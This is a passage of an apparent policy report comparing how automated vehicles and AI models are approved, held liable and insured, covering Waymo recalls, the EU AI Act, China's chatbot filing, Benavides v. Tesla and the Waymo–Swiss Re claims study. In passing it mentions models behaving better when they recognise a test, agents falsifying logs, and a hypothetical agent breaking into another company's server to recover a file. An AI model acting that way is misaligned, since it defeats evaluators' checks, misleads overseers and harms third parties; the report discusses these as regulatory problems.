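The safety case organises this material into claims, arguments and evidence. A manufacturer might claim that its robotaxi will not drive into floodwater. It could argue that the car recognises standing water and that the fleet stops running in very heavy rain. The evidence would include detection tests and records showing that the weather alerts work. An assessor can challenge any of these steps, for example by asking what happens when a burst pipe floods a street on a dry day.

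After approval, the company must report accidents, critical situations and safety-relevant faults, and regularly report mileage and operating time, according to Holzer's *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*. An authority could use these reports to calculate crash rates. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) adds that monitoring should give an early sign when a vehicle stops behaving like the system that passed the assessment, including after a software update.

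The performance requirements are broad. One is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". In its comments on the January draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objected that no driving system can meet such an absolute rule, given hidden obstacles and the laws of physics. The draft guidance is more practical. If the vehicle crashes during approval testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause and, if the system contributed, show that it has fixed the problem.

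The Alliance supported adoption of the global regulation but had other complaints. The draft doesn't say how many scenarios are enough, so a manufacturer could go on testing indefinitely. It sets no deadline for the authority's decision and provides no appeal. The Alliance also says that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft expects. Carmakers have an obvious interest in lighter checks, but the last point is serious, because an authority that can't judge the argument in a safety case may end up confirming only that the document contains every required section.

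### The competent and careful driver

The regulation's general benchmark is that a system be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". This is a stricter standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose human drivers crash twice every million miles, and impaired or distracted drivers account for 10% of the miles but 40% of the crashes. The remaining drivers then have 1.2 crashes in 900,000 miles, or about 1.3 per million, so a system could beat the average of two per million and still fail the benchmark.

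Britain has debated this choice of standard for years. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, proposes the same standard as the UN regulation. When an earlier government proposed it, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some thought it too low for a machine that does not get tired. Manufacturers replied that nobody had defined or measured a higher one. Members of the public in government workshops found the standard's wording ambiguous and tended to describe a careful driver by behaviour rather than crash statistics.

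The Alliance similarly faults the UN text for specifying neither the baseline nor how to show that a system matches it. The American carmakers would prefer to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk, which is no easier to measure. A vague human benchmark still seems better than none, because it gives an assessor a concrete question to ask about each scenario, such as whether a careful driver would have slowed down near a school.

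### A recall for floodwater

Under self-certification, nobody in the federal government has to accept an argument about floodwater before a robotaxi carries passengers. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) describes the difference as one of timing: type approval concentrates the evidence before sale, and self-certification concentrates it afterwards, in the reports the regulator searches for defects. A recent Waymo recall shows how this works:

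- On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit and drove in. Waymo changed its operations the same day, according to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).
- On 1 May, Waymo reported the defect to NHTSA. The agency's acknowledgement, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), puts the number of affected units at 3,791.
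- By 12 May, when the recall became public, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. Engineers were still working on a permanent fix, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

Waymo owned the cars, so it could restrict them all within hours without waiting for an authority to approve the change. However, it had been carrying passengers in cities with heavy rain before it discovered the problem. An assessor reading a safety case might have asked about flooding beforehand, since it is a familiar hazard, but might also have accepted a reassuring answer that turned out to be wrong.

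A recall also doesn't guarantee that the remedy works. In June 2026, Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) because its vehicles could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Some had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November, after several similar incidents, California's DMV barred the company's robotaxis from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, one of them for vehicles entering closed freeway lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo said nobody had been hurt. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed freeway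 lanes and says Waymo still had no final remedy in late November.

The June recall had therefore not solved the problem, and a state regulator restricted where the cars could drive. American self-certification is stronger in California than it looks on paper, because the state's permits serve some of the same purposes as type approval in Europe.

### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

The EU requires approval for an automated driving system, but a developer may release a general-purpose AI model there without any authority's consent. The developer has duties before release, and the AI Office can intervene if the developer doesn't fulfil them.

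The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, usually those above the threshold of 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is exceptionally safe for its size, but the Commission can reject the argument.

A developer training on 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations in about 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. In its guidelines, the Commission tells developers to estimate the total before the main training run, so notification can fall due months before release. But notification is mostly a way for developers to let the Commission know that a large model is coming, and it doesn't start a review that the model has to pass.

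The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user might. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model against theft. The code of practice that most large developers have signed also requires a report to the AI Office explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. This report resembles a safety case, and signatories normally submit it by the time they release the model. The office doesn't have to respond.

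Its powers, enforceable since August 2026, would work like this if it used them one after another:

1. The AI Office asks the developer for documents and other information.
2. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts. It can demand access through the model's programming interface, and even to source code.
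3. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce it.
4. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it.

The office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and accept binding commitments instead of giving an order. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent scientists that advises the office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model. It also describes a secure whistleblower tool for employees to report violations and a separate complaints channel for companies that build on a model.

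An order to withdraw a model is as severe as anything a vehicle authority can do. The practical difference is that a model stays on the market if the authority does nothing, whereas a car stays off it until approved. A slow or understaffed type-approval authority therefore delays manufacturers, who will complain loudly. If the AI Office is slow or understaffed, developers lose nothing and the public may not notice.

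### High-risk systems and conformity assessment

The AI Act requires a check, called conformity assessment, before high-risk AI systems are sold. These include systems for screening job applicants, scoring credit and marking exams, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. The provider must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, then sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark.

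Providers carry out this assessment themselves for most of the listed uses, which makes it closer to American self-certification than to type approval. An independent body takes part for some biometric systems, and for products such as lifts where existing law already requires one. The Act mostly leaves automated vehicles to the type-approval rules.

None of this was in effect for high-risk systems by December 2026. According to the European Commission, an amending law called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. European standards bodies also still had to finish technical standards, and without these, providers have little to measure their systems against.

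The postponement has a limited effect on frontier developers, because the high-risk rules apply to systems with a particular purpose. A company that sells a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model would have to assess the tool. The model's developer would supply documentation, but the model wouldn't need a CE mark.

### China's filing before public launch

Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and filing. In practice this covers most chatbots open to the public. The company tests its service and submits the results to the provincial cyberspace authority. Officials there review them and can test the service themselves before passing the application to the national Cyberspace Administration. A company that launches without completing the filing risks an order to suspend its service.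 By the end of 2024, the national authority had accepted filings for 302 services.

A national standard in force since November 2025 sets pass marks, which the UN regulation on driving mostly lacks. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The last requirement is sensible, because a chatbot that refused everything would otherwise pass easily.

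A test of this size separates good services from bad ones quite sharply. A service that gives unacceptable answers to 8% of the questions in the bank would pass about 99% of the time, while one that does so for 12% would pass only about 3%. But the 31 risks the test covers concern mainly political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights, so a model could pass every part and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

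The filing requirement also applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company can develop a model and use it internally without filing, and a service that calls another company's filed model goes through a lighter registration. So China has the approval step that the EU lacks, but uses it mostly to check the output that models give the public.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

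US government testing of AI models began with an agreement in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a small federal body since renamed CAISI, access to major models before and after release. That autumn, the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. They also found that publicly known tricks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most of the cases the American testers tried. Anthropic released the model, and the institutes had neither set a pass mark nor had the power to block the release.

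The executive order of June 2026 made federal review more regular, but review is still voluntary. A developer that depends on government contracts, or fears stricter legislation such as the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, has good reasons to cooperate, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. But outsiders cannot tell which result would have led officials to object, because the government does not have to publish its findings.

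| Check | What triggers it | Who assesses before launch | Can an authority refuse the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type approval of an automated vehicle | Plan to sell the vehicle | Approval authority, using the manufacturer's evidence | Yes |
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Developer | No, but the AI Office can restrict or withdraw the model |
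| EU conformity assessment, from December 2027 | A listed high-risk use | Usually the provider, sometimes an independent body | Only where an independent body must issue a certificate |
| Chinese filing | A public service that can influence opinion | Company, then cyberspace officials | Yes |
| US federal review | Developer agrees to take part | Government testers | No |

European authorities examine a robotaxi before sale but let AI developers vouch for their own models. The United States does roughly the reverse. Federal officials don't approve how a robotaxi drives, but they review some AI models before public release. This is partly because both sides had settled systems for cars long before software could drive, whereas the American review of models was a quick response to new capabilities. These differences don't show that either side has a fixed preference for checking products before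 or after sale.

### Approved for what?

A vehicle authority approves a driving system only for its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in, which makes the safety case manageable. If the system is not designed to run in snow, the manufacturer has to prove only that it recognises snow and stops safely, not that it can drive on ice.

A general-purpose model has no such limits, so a user can ask for help with an essay and then ask about viruses in the next message. Developers try to set limits, for instance with filters that block questions about biological weapons. Unlike a car in a snowstorm, however, a model may face deliberate deception, because some users work hard to disguise forbidden questions. A limit that holds in ordinary use may therefore fail under this kind of attack.

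The EU's high-risk rules avoid the difficulty by assessing a system for its intended purpose. A tool that ranks job applications can have defined users and inputs, so an assessor can test it for errors and bias in that setting. Regulators could apply the same idea to frontier models by approving one deployment, such as a coding assistant, and requiring further evidence before the model could run on its own for days. This would not address dangers from the model itself, since someone who stole it could use it outside the approved deployment.

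### Changes after approval

Software changes too often for a single approval to settle its safety. For example, Waymo told regulators in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its vehicles could stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo had released the affected software on 20 August 2025 and released a replacement 11 weeks later, on 5 November. By the time it filed the recall in December, every affected car had the new version.

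If an authority had needed 30 days to approve each release, it might have caught the fault in August. But if it had missed the fault, children would have faced the hazard for another month while the repair waited for approval. One way to avoid this delay is to let a company tighten its limits or fix a hazard at once and tell the authority afterwards, but require approval before its vehicles drive faster or in new conditions.

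The UN rules don't fully settle how to handle updates after approval. An older UN regulation requires manufacturers to judge whether an update affects an approval and to seek an extension if it does. But the working group on automated driving lists "system updates and thresholds" as future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Alliance wants assurance that a small change to the operational design domain won't require full recertification.

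AI developers change their products just as often, and can do so without touching the trained model. Giving the model a web browser, more time to work or a team of other agents can make it much more capable. Connecting a car to new equipment doesn't expand its abilities to the same degree. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories should re-evaluate models at set points and update their report when a change undermines its reasoning, but the developer decides whether a change is big enough to require an update. The same rule of direction would suit AI. Developers could release new safeguards immediately, while new tools and greater autonomy would wait for a check.

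### Weaker tests for AI

Tests of automated driving are less mature than the detail of the UN regulation suggests. The Alliance quotes NHTSA's admission that the data and methods for performance standards "do not yet exist". The motoring federation FIA says in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the real test will come when the systems operate on the road. Engineers can at least check a simulated emergency stop against a real one, but nobody can safely do the same for a test of a model's skill with biological weapons.

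In one common substitute, researchers give some novices access to a model and others only a search engine, then compare how well the two groups plan a laboratory task. The search-engine group provides a human baseline, a little like the careful driver. But the results depend on how skilled the participants are and how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities, so a low score may mean either that the model can't do something or that the testers didn't prompt it well.

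A model may also behave better because it recognises the test. Driving software doesn't do this by itself, but engineers have built such behaviour into cars. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel vehicles worldwide to detect an official emissions test and reduce pollution only while it lasted. The vehicles had passed the required checks before sale in Europe and in the United States, where self-certification covers safety but not emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the fraud by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

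Europe responded by adding on-road emissions tests and giving the Commission power to check vehicles already on sale. That experience supports the UN regulation's emphasis on monitoring vehicles in service. It also suggests that an approval scheme for AI would need evidence from real use, with evaluators choosing what to sample. A fixed set of questions would mainly show how a model handles those questions, especially once developers knew them.

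### Models that nobody sells

Type approval is based on the assumption that the serious danger begins when customers get the product. This is roughly true for cars, and permits cover test vehicles on public roads. The existing checks on AI models are mostly based on the same assumption. China's filing applies to public services, and the American review covers models that a developer plans to release. The EU AI Act leaves out research and development, and its preamble also exempts a model that a company uses purely for its own internal processes, as long as this use isn't essential to a service for others and doesn't affect people's rights.

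EU notification is a partial exception because it can give the AI Office early warning. But a developer that never intended to offer a model in Europe could argue that it had no duty to notify, since the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the EU market. The office would also struggle to order the withdrawal of a model that was never for sale.

This gap could grow for commercial reasons. Unlike a carmaker, which earns nothing from a car until it sells it, an AI developer can profit from an unreleased model by using it internally. If approval before release became slow or expensive, some developers would have a stronger reason not to release their most capable models.

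## Liability: who pays when a vehicle or an AI model causes harm

Unlike permits and type approval, liability doesn't depend on an official deciding to act, because anyone a company injures can sue. It can also apply to products that no authority has checked, including an AI model that its developer uses only internally. But courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, and the victim has to prove who caused the harm.

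### Negligence, defects and punitive damages

Someone who sues a company over an injury usually claims negligence, product liability, or both. In a negligence claim, the victim must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. In a product liability claim, the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, and in many places can win even if the manufacturer was careful.

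Florida courts use two tests for defective design, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla in the case described below. Under the first, a design is defective if the product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unsafe. A manufacturer can also be liable for inadequate warnings.

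Compensatory damages cover the victim's losses, including pain and grief. Punitive damages are an extra sum meant to punish the company and deter others. In Florida, a plaintiff can get punitive damages only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

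Autopilot is Level 2 driver assistance, so McGee was responsible for supervising it. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla shared the blame because of three design choices:

- Autopilot worked on a road that it was not designed for.
- It checked whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, but had no camera to check where the driver was looking.
- It did not brake automatically for hazards outside the car's lane.

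They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. One of their experts was Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser who had compared self-driving cars with language models in 2023.

Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone in its motion to overturn the verdict. He had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla said no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

Some of the most important evidence was a "collision snapshot" of what the car's cameras had detected. The car sent it to Tesla moments after the crash, but Tesla told the plaintiffs that it didn't have the data. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* describes how a hacker working with the plaintiffs found the data in a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory in 2024. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, which at 62 mph is 1.9 and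 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs said the data showed that Autopilot had failed to warn McGee, while Tesla said it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025). It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.57 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla does not have to pay his share.

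Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the case was still pending in August (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to throw out or at least reduce the judgment (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

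Part of the dispute is about arithmetic. Florida law caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Bloom applied this to the full $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million, well above the award. Tesla wants the court to use only its own share. It also argues that the Constitution limits the punitive damages to the amount of that share. The possible results include:

| Decision on appeal | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
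|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | None | None | None |

Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Only the last two of these outcomes would cost it less than that, before legal fees. The fourth is a real possibility, since in 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages against Tesla in another Autopilot case, partly because the system met industry standards.

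The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls the verdict an "innovation tax". It argues that the verdict discourages companies from adding safety features, because Tesla might have faced less liability if it had sold the car without any driver assistance. This is a fair concern about features that only make driving safer. But a system that steers for the driver can also encourage inattention, and Electrek says McGee believed Autopilot would prevent a crash. If so, Tesla added a new risk along with a safety feature, and it is reasonable to ask what it did about that risk.

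The Florida verdict seems to have changed how Tesla handles other cases. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese press report, Tesla has settled several cases since losing that trial, including one in September 2026 over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California, killing the driver. The terms of the California settlement are confidential, so other carmakers and the public learn less from that case than from the Florida trial.

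### When no human is driving

When a robotaxi crashes, the injured person can sue the company that built or runs it, and a jury can't assign two-thirds of the blame to an inattentive driver because the car has no driver. Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the woman its car dragged in San Francisco, about four to six times what it paid in government penalties.

When a company keeps a human in the vehicle, that person can take much of the blame for a crash. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

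Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns responsibility in advance. Each automated vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally. The company must be of good repute and have sound finances.

Some of these vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to take control but isn't driving. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, this person commits no offence. The immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and they don't do so within a set period. It doesn't cover the person's own condition, so being drunk can still be an offence. On journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems such as breakdowns.

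The 2019 version of Autopilot would not have qualified as self-driving under the Act because it needed constant supervision, so McGee would still have been the driver.

The Act mainly concerns criminal and regulatory responsibility. An earlier law, from 2018, covers compensation. It requires the insurer to pay the victim first, then lets the insurer try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

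The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the government false safety information or withhold required information. Individuals, including senior managers who agreed to the offence, can face up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of accident, and such an accident then kills or seriously injures someone. Cruise's incomplete account of the dragging might have led to charges under a rule like this. SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but it carries no prison terms, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

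These British rules are not yet fully in effect. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the Future of Automated Vehicles* gives 2027 as the target for full implementation, and ministers can't authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect. No comparable law specifies in advance which company is responsible for what an AI agent does.

### Suits against AI developers

American courts have begun to apply ordinary tort law to chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on the company's app, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The company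 and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and helped him plan it. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says he broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. In its defence, Tesla also blamed the person using its product.

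A suit filed that December is closer to Benavides because the victim was not the user. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her. Adams could not have read ChatGPT's warnings or agreed to its terms, just as Benavides Leon had no say in how McGee used Autopilot.

AI developers have also won liability cases. ChatGPT generated a false statement for a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court rejected Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the statement and Walters had suffered no loss.

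Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case. Attorney General Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face intrusion doesn't depend on an injured person suing.

### The EU's revised directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Member states apply it through their national laws to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. Free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

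The directive makes these things easier to prove. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

Unlike Florida law, the directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a third party contributed to the harm. If the Benavides jury had applied this rule, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensatory damages and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. However, European courts usually award much less for such injuries, and the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

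The directive's main weakness for AI is the narrow range of damage it covers. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Companies can't claim, so the directive would not have helped Hugging Face recover the cost of the intrusion. Member states can also let a developer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer whose model fails in a new way would probably try this defence.

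A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have let courts hearing negligence claims presume a link between a developer's fault and what its AI system did. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A company attacked by an AI agent must therefore rely on national negligence or contract law, which varies across the EU's 27 members.

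### Unintended actions in the SAFE AI Act draft

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The Hugging Face intrusion is the kind of case such a rule would cover. Like the British approach to automated vehicles, the rule would hold a company responsible for what its system does when no human is directing it.

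The word "unintended" is hard to apply when a user intends a result but not the method. For example, a user might tell an agent to recover a lost file, and the agent might break into another company's server to get it. If a criminal orders the same break-in, the action is intended, and the victim would probably have to sue the developer under ordinary negligence law. The clause would therefore help victims more when models escape control than when people misuse them.

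### Proving what the model caused

The snapshot in Benavides let both sides examine the last two seconds before the crash. Developers that run models on their own servers can have better records, such as the full text of a conversation. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without keeping logs. Records can also be unreliable, as when OpenAI's agents falsified logs.

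Misuse is harder to trace because it can take many steps. Someone planning a biological attack might consult several models over a year, along with textbooks and a friend who works in a laboratory. Suppose the attacker had a 10% chance of success without one particular model and a 15% chance with it. If the attack succeeds, the chance that this model made the difference is 5 in 15, or one-third. Civil courts normally require a probability above 50%, so the developer might pay nothing, even though its model increased the risk by half. A claimant relying on this evidence alone would have to show that the model more than doubled the attacker's chance.

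Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because the victim still has to prove causation. A court could instead make each developer pay in proportion to the risk it added, but American courts have done this only in a few kinds of case.

There may also be several companies between the developer and the victim. A hospital might buy a scheduling tool from a small firm that built it on a frontier model. If the tool cancels urgent appointments, the hospital can blame the firm, the firm can blame the model, and the developer can say the firm ignored instructions for using the model. The firm may be the easiest to sue but unable to pay. If the law makes each defendant pay only its own share, a developer found 10% responsible for losses of $129 million would pay $12.9 million.

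Court cases are also slow. The Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash. The plaintiffs could still argue about the 2019 car, but after a similar delay, a model involved in a 2026 incident would be several generations out of date. Even so, the prospect of a large award might influence how the developer builds its current models, if it expects to be in business when the award is made.

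### Losses that no company can pay

Liability encourages a company to take care only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in damage, the developer responsible could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, and a precaution would remove a 0.1% chance of the catastrophe. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society (0.1% of $1 trillion) but saves the developer only $100 million in expected liability, so a purely self-interested developer would refuse to spend $200 million on it. If the catastrophe caused human extinction, the developer could not be held liable at all.

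Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should be able to award punitive damages that reflect the larger risk, even if they find no malice or recklessness. He also favours strict liability for developers of advanced AI, because he considers their work abnormally dangerous, and would require them to carry liability insurance.

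In the example, the developer's expected liability falls $900 million short of the expected harm. Suppose the same carelessness has a 10% chance of causing a minor incident, such as a break-in that costs another company $5 million. Punitive damages of $9 billion for that incident would make up the difference, since 10% of $9 billion is $900 million. The developer could afford this and would now have a financial reason to take the precaution.

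The proposal depends on minor incidents being much more likely than catastrophes. If the chance of a minor incident were only 0.5%, the award would have to be $180 billion, which the developer could not pay. If no incident came before the catastrophe, there would be no earlier case in which to award the damages.

The size of the award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If one expert told the jury that the chance of catastrophe was 0.1% and another said 0.01%, the right award could be $9 billion under the first estimate or $900 million under the second. Weil can reply that ignoring the risk amounts to setting it at zero, which is probably a worse estimate than either. But a company would struggle to plan for awards that vary this much, and might give up useful products to avoid them.

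American constitutional law is probably the biggest obstacle to Weil's approach. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will be lawful. For a $5 million loss, this suggests a limit of about $45 million, or 0.5% of what Weil's approach would require. Courts may consider the potential harm to the plaintiff, but the Supreme Court has barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case, who would include most of the potential victims of an AI catastrophe. A legislature could remove the need to prove recklessness, but not these constitutional limits.

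Large awards for near misses would also give developers a strong reason to hide any that nobody else had noticed. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for failing to report an incident would do little to deter this if reporting one could lead to a $9 billion award.

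## Insurance: robotaxi claims data and the gaps in cover for AI

Insurance lets a company swap an unpredictable court award for a regular premium. It can also work as a safety lever. A government can make cover a condition of operating, which keeps a company off the road if no insurer will take it on. An insurer can charge riskier customers more, inspect them, and refuse to renew their policies until they fix the problems it finds.

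However, a company may take less care once someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) concludes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to reduce it outweigh this effect. Those efforts can include making customers pay the first part of each claim, requiring particular precautions, and refusing to pay after gross negligence. Some insurers have also funded safety research or lobbied for stricter rules, as they did for airbags. Others have underpriced policies to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, though it did not fund the article.

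### Insurance requirements for automated vehicles

To get a deployment permit in California, a manufacturer must show that it could pay damages after a crash. State law sets the amount at $5 million. Under draft regulations from the California DMV, the manufacturer can use an insurance policy, proof of self-insurance or a surety bond, which is another company's promise to pay if the manufacturer doesn't. Covington lists the same options under the final 2026 rules.

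The required cover is less than Cruise reportedly paid the woman its car dragged. A wealthy company can also insure itself, in which case no outside insurer examines its vehicles. The requirement therefore does more to ensure that a small company can compensate people it injures than to make a large company safer.

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first and recover the money afterwards, so victims don't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer, which can afford the technical argument, takes it on instead. A family would struggle to prove a fault in a car's perception software, but an insurer facing 50 similar claims could hire engineers once and use their findings in every case.

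If an owner neglects safety-critical software updates, the Act still requires the insurer to pay other victims but lets it recover the money from the owner. Ministers have not yet authorised a self-driving vehicle, so nobody knows how well insurers' claims against manufacturers will succeed.

### The Waymo and Swiss Re study

The best public claims data on robotaxis come from Waymo and Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers). Their first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles. Carrier Management (2023) reported that Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. The injury result is not conclusive, because human drivers would have had only about four injury claims over that distance.

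The second study, from December 2024, covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers counted third-party liability claims, in which somebody else seeks compensation for damage or injury. They compared Waymo's claims with Swiss Re's data on human drivers, which covered more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. They also made a stricter comparison with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which Waymo (2024) describes as having features such as automatic emergency braking. Human Progress, a website, quotes the number of claims behind the percentages:

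| Type of claim | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Reduction against newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% | 90% |

Two injury claims is a small number to base an estimate on. If the figure for human drivers is exact, the 95% range for the reduction in injury claims is about 72% to 99%, and even 72% would be a big improvement. Both claims were still open when the study appeared, so Waymo might not have had to pay either one.

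The study was not an independent evaluation, because Waymo employees were among the authors and Waymo supplied the mileage. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* calls it a "non-paid partnership" between the two companies. One advantage of claims data over the crash reports that companies send to NHTSA is that the injured person starts the process.

Other research found a smaller reduction in crashes overall. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison of police-reported crashes over 7.1 million Waymo miles, which found 55% fewer crashes and 80% fewer crashes with an injury. The paper also puts Waymo's driverless total at 200 million miles by February 2026, so the Swiss Re study covers about an eighth of it. Waymo began taking the public onto freeways after the Swiss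 Re study, so an insurer can't use it to estimate what the closed-lane incidents of 2026 might cost.

### A premium for one robotaxi

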